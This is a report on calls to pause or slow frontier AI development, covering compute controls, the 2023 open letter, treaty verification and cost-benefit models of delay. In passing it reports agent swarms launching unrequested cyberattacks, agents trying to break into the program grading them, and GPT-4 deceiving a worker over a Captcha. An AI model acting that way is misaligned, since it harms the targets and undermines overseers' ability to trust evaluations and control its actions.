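# Calls to pause AI development, and whether delay is feasible

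## What a pause on AI could mean

A pause on AI is a deliberate stop to some stage of building or releasing advanced AI systems, either for a set period or until a condition is met. Researchers, campaigners, governments and the heads of AI companies have called for one since 2023, and a few have carried one out. Most of those calling for a pause worry that these systems are gaining abilities faster than people are learning to control them. Pacing, a milder idea, slows improvement in AI capabilities without stopping development.

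Both proposals concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A few companies, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), train them in a few places, but people use them almost everywhere. Halting chip production would be very different from halting use of the models, so this section first describes the steps from one to the other.

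### From chips to released weights

Training a frontier model requires specialised chips to carry out an enormous number of arithmetic operations, known as compute and counted in operations, or FLOP. The first stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can gather that much hardware, which makes controlling chips an attractive way to intervene. Manufacturers could refuse to sell them, governments could block their export, and data-centre owners could refuse to run a job. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to stop training runs above an agreed size, using hardware limits, chip tracing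 and legal powers for regulators. But halting chip sales would not stop the chips already installed. Developers have also learned to spread one training job over several data centres, so they depend less on a single huge site that an inspector could find.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model processes vast amounts of text, images or sound and gains broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines it, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The result is a set of numbers called weights, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. The developer, or a company that rents out the chips, can halt a training run at any time. The government of the country where the data centre stands can also do this if it has the legal power and knows about the run.

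A ban on large pre-training runs would leave a wide gap because it would not cover post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them. OpenAI's chief scientist wants companies to use "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a raw model compresses text, in setting limits for themselves. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer points out a similar problem with this measure, which is that it does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage (Kaplan, 2026).

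AI companies' staff use new models before the public sees them, and some models are never released. In practice only the developer can stop this internal use, because outsiders know little about it and a government would first have to find out what was happening. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. Carried far enough, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

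A ban on public release would let companies keep developing more capable models internally, and might free up chips for that work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that uses 66% of its compute to make models more capable and about 19% to serve customers. In the paper's paced scenario, the research share falls to 20% and the customer share rises to 51%. These figures are only illustrative, but if real companies divide their compute similarly, a ban on release would leave out most of the activity that a slowdown is meant to slow.

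At the public deployment stage, the company keeps the model's weights on machines it controls and gives users access through a website, an app or a programming interface. So it can change the model, withdraw it, or block users who appear to be in a particular country (geoblocking). A government can demand the same within its own territory, as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023. Users elsewhere keep their access, and work on the next model continues.

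Some developers go further and publish the weights, which makes the model an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The developer or its government can stop the release only before it happens. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that opening a model can't be undone, and that the developer gives up its power to restrict access, watch for misuse or roll back a release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops open models. Use of open models is still somewhat limited, because the largest ones take a lot of compute and skill to run and modify. Keeping the weights secret doesn't completely stop a model's abilities from spreading either, because another developer can train a smaller model on its outputs. This technique, called distillation, spreads existing abilities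 cheaply but cannot directly advance the frontier.

### What stops, who stops it, and until when

The word "pause" leaves four things open: what stops, who stops it, what ends the stop, and whether rivals have to stop too.

A pause on AI could mean withholding a model or halting training, and OpenAI did both in September 2026. It decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Withholding a model keeps it from the public but does not by itself stop training. OpenAI also halted training of its latest models after its agents (AI systems that act on their own) behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*. A halt in training does not remove models already on sale.

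The scope of a single pause can be unclear. OpenAI announced one in summer 2026 after its agents carried out a cyberattack. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described it as a pause in "frontier training efforts", while ABC News (2026) headlined its report *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*. The best-known request for a pause was also narrow. The open letter of March 2023, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training models larger than OpenAI's GPT-4. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) made clear that other research and products already on the market could continue.

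How far a pause reaches depends on who imposes it. A company can halt its own work overnight and restart it just as quickly. A government can act against companies in its territory and services offered there. The United States has this power over much of frontier training, but President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the country would not be "putting on brakes". Companies can also agree on limits among themselves, as several of their leaders proposed that autumn. Countries could sign a treaty, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence (AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) to be catastrophic, has drafted one.

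A pause can end on a set date or when a condition is met. The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, even though the Future of Life Institute expected the coordination it hoped for to take longer. In September 2026, OpenAI set a condition that it would judge itself, saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

A pause could end on a fixed date or when certain conditions are met. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, grades the possible endings of a treaty that caps training compute. A fixed date scores high on verifiability, because anyone can check whether it has passed, but low on accuracy, because nothing guarantees that the risk will have fallen by then. Developers who expect the cap to lapse can also spend the wait building up unused chips, methods and data, usually called an overhang, which could allow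 a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. A condition tied to progress in safety research and society's readiness scores high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability, and earlier treaties don't offer much of a model. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specified what would count as enough success to end the restrictions. He suggests a compromise of five years of limits, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for lifting them.

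The effect of a pause may depend most on whether it also binds rivals. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 standard tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, and the frontier was rising by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap between them amounted to a little over four months of progress. If one of the leading companies had stopped training then and the others had continued, they would have caught up in roughly that time. The gap between countries is somewhat wider, but Finke still puts American models only around seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

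Even a pause that binds rival countries can become harder to enforce over time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China stop frontier development together in 2035 and restart in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if both countries keep adding compute while honouring any such pause, a country that cheats late needs less time to reach the frozen frontier than one that cheats early. Inspectors would therefore have less and less time to catch it.

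### Progress without more chips

Another weakness of a cap on compute is that researchers keep finding better methods and data, so reaching the same capability takes less compute each year. The speed of this algorithmic progress largely determines how long a cap would remain effective.

Ho and colleagues estimate that speed with a simple model. They write a model's capability as $C = k \log F + b$, where $F$ is the compute used in training, $k$ is how much capability rises with extra compute, and $b$ is the quality of the methods. To find $k$, they compared Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. The average across three generations was 0.168. They then used this value to calculate $b$ for each frontier model, and found that it rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of $\exp(0.297/0.168)$,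 or about six.

At that rate, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ in a year and $3 \times 10^{24}$ in two. The paper also estimates that capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed fixed, compared with 0.55 when compute grows as well. On these figures, freezing the size of training runs would slow annual progress by a little under half. Finke therefore warns that a ceiling on training compute would not by itself pause AI development, even if it were set below the level companies commonly use.

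The sixfold figure is uncertain, as its authors acknowledge. Depending on which generation of Llama supplies $k$, the annual factor could be from 1 (no progress) to 50. Even small errors in this factor compound. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would lower the size at which a chip cluster needs monitoring by a factor of three each year to keep up with better methods. If the true factor is six, that limit would be eight times too loose after three years.

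The figure could also be too high for a world under a compute cap, because some improvements help only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that most of the tested innovations were small, and together made models less than ten times as efficient. Much larger gains came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the move to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. With compute frozen, gains like those would be smaller.

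Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how much smaller the gain from new methods could be without growth in compute. A company trains a model in 2025 with $10^{25}$ operations and a better one in 2026 with $3 \times 10^{25}$. Its old methods would have needed $10^{26}$ to match the new model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tests the new methods at the 2025 scale instead, the old ones would need only $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ to match them, and the gain drops to 2.5. Davidson guesses that this correction is small when companies measure progress over short intervals. That seems plausible for the first year or so of a cap, but the missing compute should reduce gains more over a long freeze.

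The sixfold estimate also predates the events of 2026. In November, AP (2026) reported an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If AI systems are now speeding up the search for better methods, sixfold could be too low today, even if it was accurate for 2025.

### Three tests for a pause

The later sections judge each measure by whether it stopped what it aimed to stop, whether it delayed frontier AI development anywhere, and whether anyone used the extra time. A measure can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. For example, a government might block a chatbot nationwide without delaying its developer's training at all.

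A measure should be judged by whether it stopped what it targeted. The 2023 letter was about training, so ChatGPT staying online doesn't make it a failure. If an order targets a service, however, users who found a way around it count against its success.

Delay to the frontier is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the measure. The closest available guide is the trend in the best models' scores. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from the research group Epoch AI, finds that the best scores began to rise nearly twice as fast in April 2024. But such changes are hard to detect reliably. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, it typically took two or three months to detect a doubling in the speed of progress, and it raised a false alarm in 38% of runs where nothing had changed. A halt of a few weeks at one company would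 probably not visibly change the trend, so an unchanged trend is only weak evidence that the halt had no effect. A long halt binding all the leading developers should be visible in the trend if it worked.

Evidence that a pause was used well would be a safeguard, law, test or agreement that would not have existed without it. Heath reported that OpenAI moved resources to safety during its summer halt, which is a start. Even a well-used pause may not be enough. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that pauses while safety research reduces the danger. The pause has to begin before the danger crosses an acceptable level, last long enough to make resumed development safe, and end before a rival catches up. In one worked case, the research would take 35.5 months, but the developer's lead is 12 months. Even if it spent all 12 months on safety, the developer would still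 have to choose between restarting too early and losing its lead.

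## The 2023 open letter for a six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The best-known request for an AI pause, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was dated 22 March. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Copies spread on social media before the institute meant to publish the letter, and it was public by 28 March.

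### What the letter asked for

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". In the institute's FAQs, they explained that the laboratories would probably like to pause but felt pressure from competitors to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly.

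The letter also set out work for the six months. Laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The protocols would have to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers set up dedicated regulators, certification, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. Other proposals included tracking large pools of compute, watermarking synthetic media and building institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI might cause. The institute hoped above all that competing companies would use the pause to coordinate on how to proceed more safely. It thought the pause could also help channel political will towards the wider measures, which would take longer than six months.

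The GPT-4 threshold was the weakest part of the request. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, complained that "more powerful than GPT-4" was unclear, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute suggested using training compute as a stand-in, which has the advantage that developers know it before a run starts, when they can only guess how capable the model will be. However, OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's compute, so its rivals could not tell exactly what the threshold was.

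The demand for verification was just as vague. The letter named no inspector and no method of inspection. It proposed a government moratorium as a fallback but did not set a deadline or specify which governments should act. A laboratory that wanted to comply would have had to work out most of the terms itself.

### Who signed, and why

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. By September there were over 30,000, and the letter's web page now shows 31,810. Besides Bengio and Russell, the signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Gary Marcus. The early list was unreliable because some people maliciously added others' names before the institute tightened its checks. Musk's signature raised questions about the institute's funding, as Reuters reported that his foundation was a major donor.

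People who signed the letter did not necessarily expect a pause, or even want this one. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, received contributions from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had signed with much hope that laboratories would stop for six months. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", but valued a public statement from technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Others hoped to prompt regulators to act, or to give cautious companies a justification for slowing down. The sample is small and self-selected, so it can't represent all 30,000 signatories.

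Still, the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, described his aims in much the same way. Six months after the letter, he told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal had been to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down, because many feared being called Luddites. If so, judging the letter only by whether training stopped would miss much of what its organisers wanted. But the letter did call for training to stop, and its critics reasonably took that request literally.

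### Too little, too much, or the wrong target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none. But he feared what would happen once AI became smarter than humans, and he argued that nobody could calculate in advance when it would cross the critical thresholds. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs.

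Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Its first footnote refers to "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted from harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs.

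The institute held that people could worry about present and future harms together. This answers the complaint that the letter drew attention away from present harms better than it answers the complaint that a pause would not remedy them. The proposed pause would have left GPT-4 and every other existing product on sale, so it would have done little for an artist whose work was already in the training data or a worker who filtered disturbing text.

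Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, opposed the pause. They explained why on 7 April 2023 in an online event, *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea*. In the transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun argues that governments should regulate products that reach the public but leave research and development alone, since research is also how technology becomes safer. He considers it premature to discuss how to make human-level AI safe before anyone has a blueprint for it, and compares this to designing seatbelts before the car exists.

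LeCun's distinction between research and product development did not clearly exempt the work that the letter targeted. Later in the same conversation, he said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, so by his own account, pausing the next such model would not have been a pause in research. He still had another objection to a pause. When an audience member asked what would justify one, he said that regulators should wait for evidence of real harm in a small trial before stopping a product.

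Ng (2023) raised more practical objections in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, a summary of the discussion. He argued that a pause was unworkable unless governments enforced it, and that enforcement would do even more damage to competition and innovation. He also thought six months would make little difference because human-level AI was decades away. He was right that the laboratories would not stop voluntarily. His timescale looks much less plausible now, because by September 2026 the head of one leading laboratory was warning that AI had begun to build its own successors.

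OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a milder response at an MIT event on 13 April. He agreed with parts of the letter's argument but said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Business Insider quoted him saying that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between finishing its training and releasing it, although the letter was about training rather than release.

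### What the laboratories did next

No leading laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter, and new models kept appearing:

| Date in 2023 | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May | Google | Released PaLM 2 and announced that Gemini was in training |
| 11 July | Anthropic | Released Claude 2 |
| 18 July | Meta | Released Llama 2 as an open-weight model |
| 31 August | Baidu | Opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public in China |
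| 6 September | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Released Falcon 180B as an open-weight model |

Most of the models in this table were probably below the letter's threshold, so they did not violate the pause it proposed. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training data. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion weights and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives about $8 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Falcon 180B had 180 billion weights and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives about $4 \times 10^{24}$. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around $2 \times 10^{25}$, about five times the figure for Falcon.

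OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 at the time either. Altman said so at the MIT event, and The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reported it the next day. It seems unlikely that the letter was the reason, since he thought little of its technical content. Gemini was the clearest candidate for a training run that the pause would have stopped. Google released the first Gemini models that December and reported that the largest beat GPT-4 on most tests.

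Even full compliance with the pause might have delayed only one or two major models by a few months. Laboratories may have had other large runs under way that they did not disclose, and a pause would also have delayed any run due to start that summer. But a ban on training above GPT-4's level affected few developers in the spring of 2023, because few could yet reach that level. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, had itself described the target as "a very small pool of actors".

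Elon Musk, one of the letter's most famous signatories, had registered a new company, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the date on the letter, as eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* reported from a state business filing. He presented it publicly as xAI in July, and it released its first Grok model in November. This didn't break the terms of the letter, which did not ask anyone to stay out of AI. But a halt to frontier development would have helped a newcomer, and the timing made it easier for critics to doubt his motives.

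The letter failed in its main request. A year later, the institute's executive director acknowledged in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that the companies had not paused and, if anything, had sped up. In spring 2023, the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, one of the students' interviewees, thought companies might be moving a little more slowly than they otherwise would, but he admitted that it was impossible to know. Nobody seems to have produced evidence of such a slowdown since.

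### Effects on debate and policy

When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) credited the letter with starting a global discussion of AI risk. It pointed to hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. But in the same press release, Marcus complained of "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities" and said that no new laws had passed.

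That autumn, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring AI developers to share safety test results with the government, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, and the United States followed with its own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the creation of new institutions after experts raised alarms as a sign that fear of losing control of AI influences governments. That may be right, but it does not show how much the letter contributed. Some of the policy work also began before the letter, including the European Commission's AI law, which was proposed in 2021.

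ChatGPT is the obvious alternative explanation for the public alarm and the political response. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed 5,846 news articles from the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. Media attention to AI rose tenfold after the launch, and coverage began to associate AI more closely with danger and to focus more on experts and political leaders. The letter appeared about four months after the launch, so it could have contributed only to the later part of this shift. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, online coverage of ChatGPT was already picking up in January and February.

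Opinion polls have a similar limitation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that about 60% of respondents to one 2023 poll supported the proposed six-month pause. This is good evidence that the idea was popular once people heard of it, but showing that the letter changed anyone's mind would require a comparable poll from before it appeared.

There are a few direct signs of the letter's influence. The institute reported within days that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, was using the letter to press its member states to move faster on its AI ethics principles. Tegmark was also invited to speak to senators at a forum on AI that October, for which he submitted *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (Tegmark, 2023). But UNESCO's principles already existed before the letter, and Tegmark's invitation was not a change in the law.

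The letter's main effect may have been to make worry about AI respectable, as Tegmark had hoped. Goudarzi (2023) reported that in May 2023 Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined more than 350 researchers, executives and others in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman had criticised the pause letter weeks earlier, but the new statement did not ask anyone to stop training, which made it much easier for the head of an AI company to sign. The signatories may have been responding to the advances in AI that prompted the letter rather than to the letter itself, and the evidence does not show which mattered more.

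### Was 2023 too early?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI, but he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that pausing or slowing AI in 2023 "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to control more powerful AI would have been like trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

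His argument resembles LeCun's point about seatbelts, and it is strong for laboratory research, because researchers can't test a defence against an ability that no model has. But the early models were a little more informative than the comparison with bacteria suggests. The institute's FAQs cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which described how the model could be prompted to trick a human worker into solving a Captcha, a test meant to keep machines out. One prompted example differs greatly from the agents of 2026, but it was an early example of the kind of deception that researchers now study.

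Aguirre argued against waiting in 2024, two years before Amodei's essay. He complained that even companies that took safety seriously kept experimenting until the danger was obvious before considering a pause. By this reasoning, the lack of frightening behaviour in 2023 was no reason to delay a pause, because the institutions needed to respond to such behaviour would take years to build.

Much of the work the letter proposed did not require more capable models. Governments could have drafted liability rules, trained auditors and learned to track large pools of compute while GPT-4 was still the most powerful system. Amodei's own 2026 plan is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies and then ask the companies to agree on common safety standards. The 2023 letter had already called for independent audits and shared protocols. Amodei is probably right that six more months with the 2023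 models would have taught alignment researchers little, but this objection does not show that the time would have been useless to regulators and auditors, who still had most of that work to do in 2026.

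## What delay would buy and what it would cost

In 2023 Amodei saw no use for extra time, but by 2026 he thought it would be well worth having. Others had argued for years about the benefits and drawbacks of a delay, and most of that argument doesn't depend on whether anyone could enforce one.

### The case for going slower

The argument for delay has a simple form:

1. AI capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems.
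2. Some of the failures that could follow can't be undone.
3. People can turn extra time into safety.
4. So it is worth slowing down, unless the delay costs more than the added safety is worth.

Evidence has grown recently that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to control them. Amodei calls for a slowdown because, in 2026, AI systems began to speed up the building of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to break into the program that was grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

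The evidence that AI could cause irreversible failures, such as human extinction, is mostly expert opinion. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. These are guesses about something that has never happened, but they are high enough to make delay a serious question.

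*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) is the best-known defence of the idea that extra time can be used to make AI safer. Katja Grace, writing for the research group AI Impacts, complains that people who fear extinction from AI will attempt wildly ambitious technical fixes but dismiss slowing down as too hard. She points out that a one-year delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, of which only a tiny fraction has to be useful. Safety research and policy work would continue, relations between countries might improve, and the public might come to support a longer delay. People changed their minds very quickly in February 2020, for example, as evidence about Covid accumulated.

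The case for delay depends mostly on the premise that researchers would learn something useful in the extra time. If they learn nothing, the same danger arrives later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, inspect them and hold them back. That is a reason to want more time, but a badly used year could leave the risk unchanged.

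People who accept that AI is dangerous still disagree about a pause. In September 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a debate among people who all took the danger seriously. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised it the following month in *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023). He reports that the participants couldn't agree on what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, or whether it would make things better or worse. Two of the objections he describes are that a pause could replace gradual progress with sudden progress, and that it could hand the lead to China or to less careful companies.

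### Lives lost by waiting

The most obvious drawback of delay is that it would postpone the good that advanced AI might do. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, slowing AI down will lead to deaths that could have been prevented, and delay would have to improve safety enough to make up for them.

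A rough sum gives a threshold. About 60 million people die each year out of 8 billion. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a fraction $f$ of those deaths. A year's delay then costs $60f$ million lives. If the delay also cuts the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by $\Delta$, it saves $8{,}000\Delta$ million lives on average. The two are equal when

$$\Delta = \frac{60f}{8{,}000} = 0.0075f,$$

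or $0.75f$ percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay has to cut the risk by about 0.38 points. If it would prevent one death in ten, 0.075 points is enough.

Whether a delay exceeds this threshold depends on the size of the risk and how fast safety work reduces it. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a year of work would remove a tenth of it expects a one-year delay to lower the risk by one percentage point. That exceeds the threshold even if AI would prevent all deaths. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, equally productive work lowers it by only 0.1 points, which exceeds the threshold only if AI would prevent fewer than about one in seven deaths. Nobody has a good measurement of how fast safety work reduces the risk.

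The right value of $f$ is also not obvious. It should include only deaths that the delayed models would have prevented, which is a reason to set it low. Grace suggests that specialised AI of the kind that already exists could do a lot for medicine and longevity, and a halt in training frontier models would not stop that work. The years that new treatments need for trials and to reach most patients are a weaker reason, because a year's delay pushes back the whole schedule and eventually leads to about as many deaths as it would if treatments arrived at once.

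The threshold changes a great deal with what one decides to count:

| What counts | Cut in risk that a one-year delay must achieve (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Lives of people alive now | $0.75f$ |
| Years of life, if each prevented death adds 10 years | $0.19f$ |
| Years of life, if AI gives everyone the same very long life | $0.75f$ |
| Years weighted by quality, if AI also makes life twice as good | $1.25 + 0.19f$ |
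| Lives, including 100 future people for each person alive now | $0.007f$ |

Most people who die in a given year are old, so ordinary medicine might give each of them another 10 years, while a catastrophe would take about 40 years from the average person. That makes the loss from delay look about a quarter as large as it would if every death counted equally. If AI stopped ageing altogether, the old would have as much to gain as everyone else, and the reduction in risk needed to justify delay would go back up. Improvements in quality of life also favour speed, because a year's delay would make everyone wait longer for them, including people in no danger of dying.

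If future people count, the lives lost during a delay are almost negligible next to the lives that extinction would prevent. But pandemics, wars and other dangers continue in the meantime, so this doesn't justify waiting forever. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) puts the best time to deploy at the point where another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by no more than the risk that a year of those other dangers would add. If they had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the AI risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

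### Risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to spread concern about extinction from AI, has since made the most detailed case that long delays would be harmful. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counts only the interests of people already alive. For them, he argues, building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

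He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that with it, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when $(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$, so any risk below 97% is worth taking. This threshold is so high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

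The comparison with never launching matters only if a pause might become permanent. Bostrom thinks it might, because the people in charge at any given time could always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer. Grace finds the fear that AI research would never restart so strange that she suspects she is missing part of the argument.

For a temporary delay, Bostrom uses a model in which people die at a constant rate $m_0$ before the launch and a much lower rate $m_1$ after a successful one. The chance of catastrophe starts at $p_0$ and shrinks at a rate $r$ as safety work goes on. The best time to launch is then

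$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or immediately if the formula gives a negative number. Some of the results are:

| Fall in risk per year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
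| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays make sense when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting is pointless unless the risk is enormous, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done.

However, the model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. That would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. The real number is lower because most people with decades left to live are in little danger this year. Using the real rate of 0.75% in his formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years, for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since today's population would age during the wait, but even a death rate of 1% gives between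 eight and nine years. So with more realistic death rates, his approach can support a fairly long delay.

The best length of delay in the same case also depends on what Bostrom counts. If people discount the future by 3% a year, it rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch immediately. Adding the assumption that each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before brings the delay back up to 1.1 years. A reader can easily find reasonable assumptions that support the answer they want.

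How long people would be willing to wait also depends on their risk of dying soon. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, so even a tiny gain in safety is worth a year's wait. For a patient with a 10% chance of dying within the year, the gain would have to be more than a hundred times larger. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy that prioritizes the worst off should therefore allow less delay.

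Bostrom's decision to count only people now alive has drawn the most criticism. Commenters on his paper objected that people alive today care about their children and about humanity continuing. One argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think this view is correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible one and is worth working out. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, so his objection doesn't rest only on concern for future generations.

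### Money and years of life

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, gets more cautious answers because he starts with income instead of lifespan. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he considers an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use, and asks how long people should let it run.

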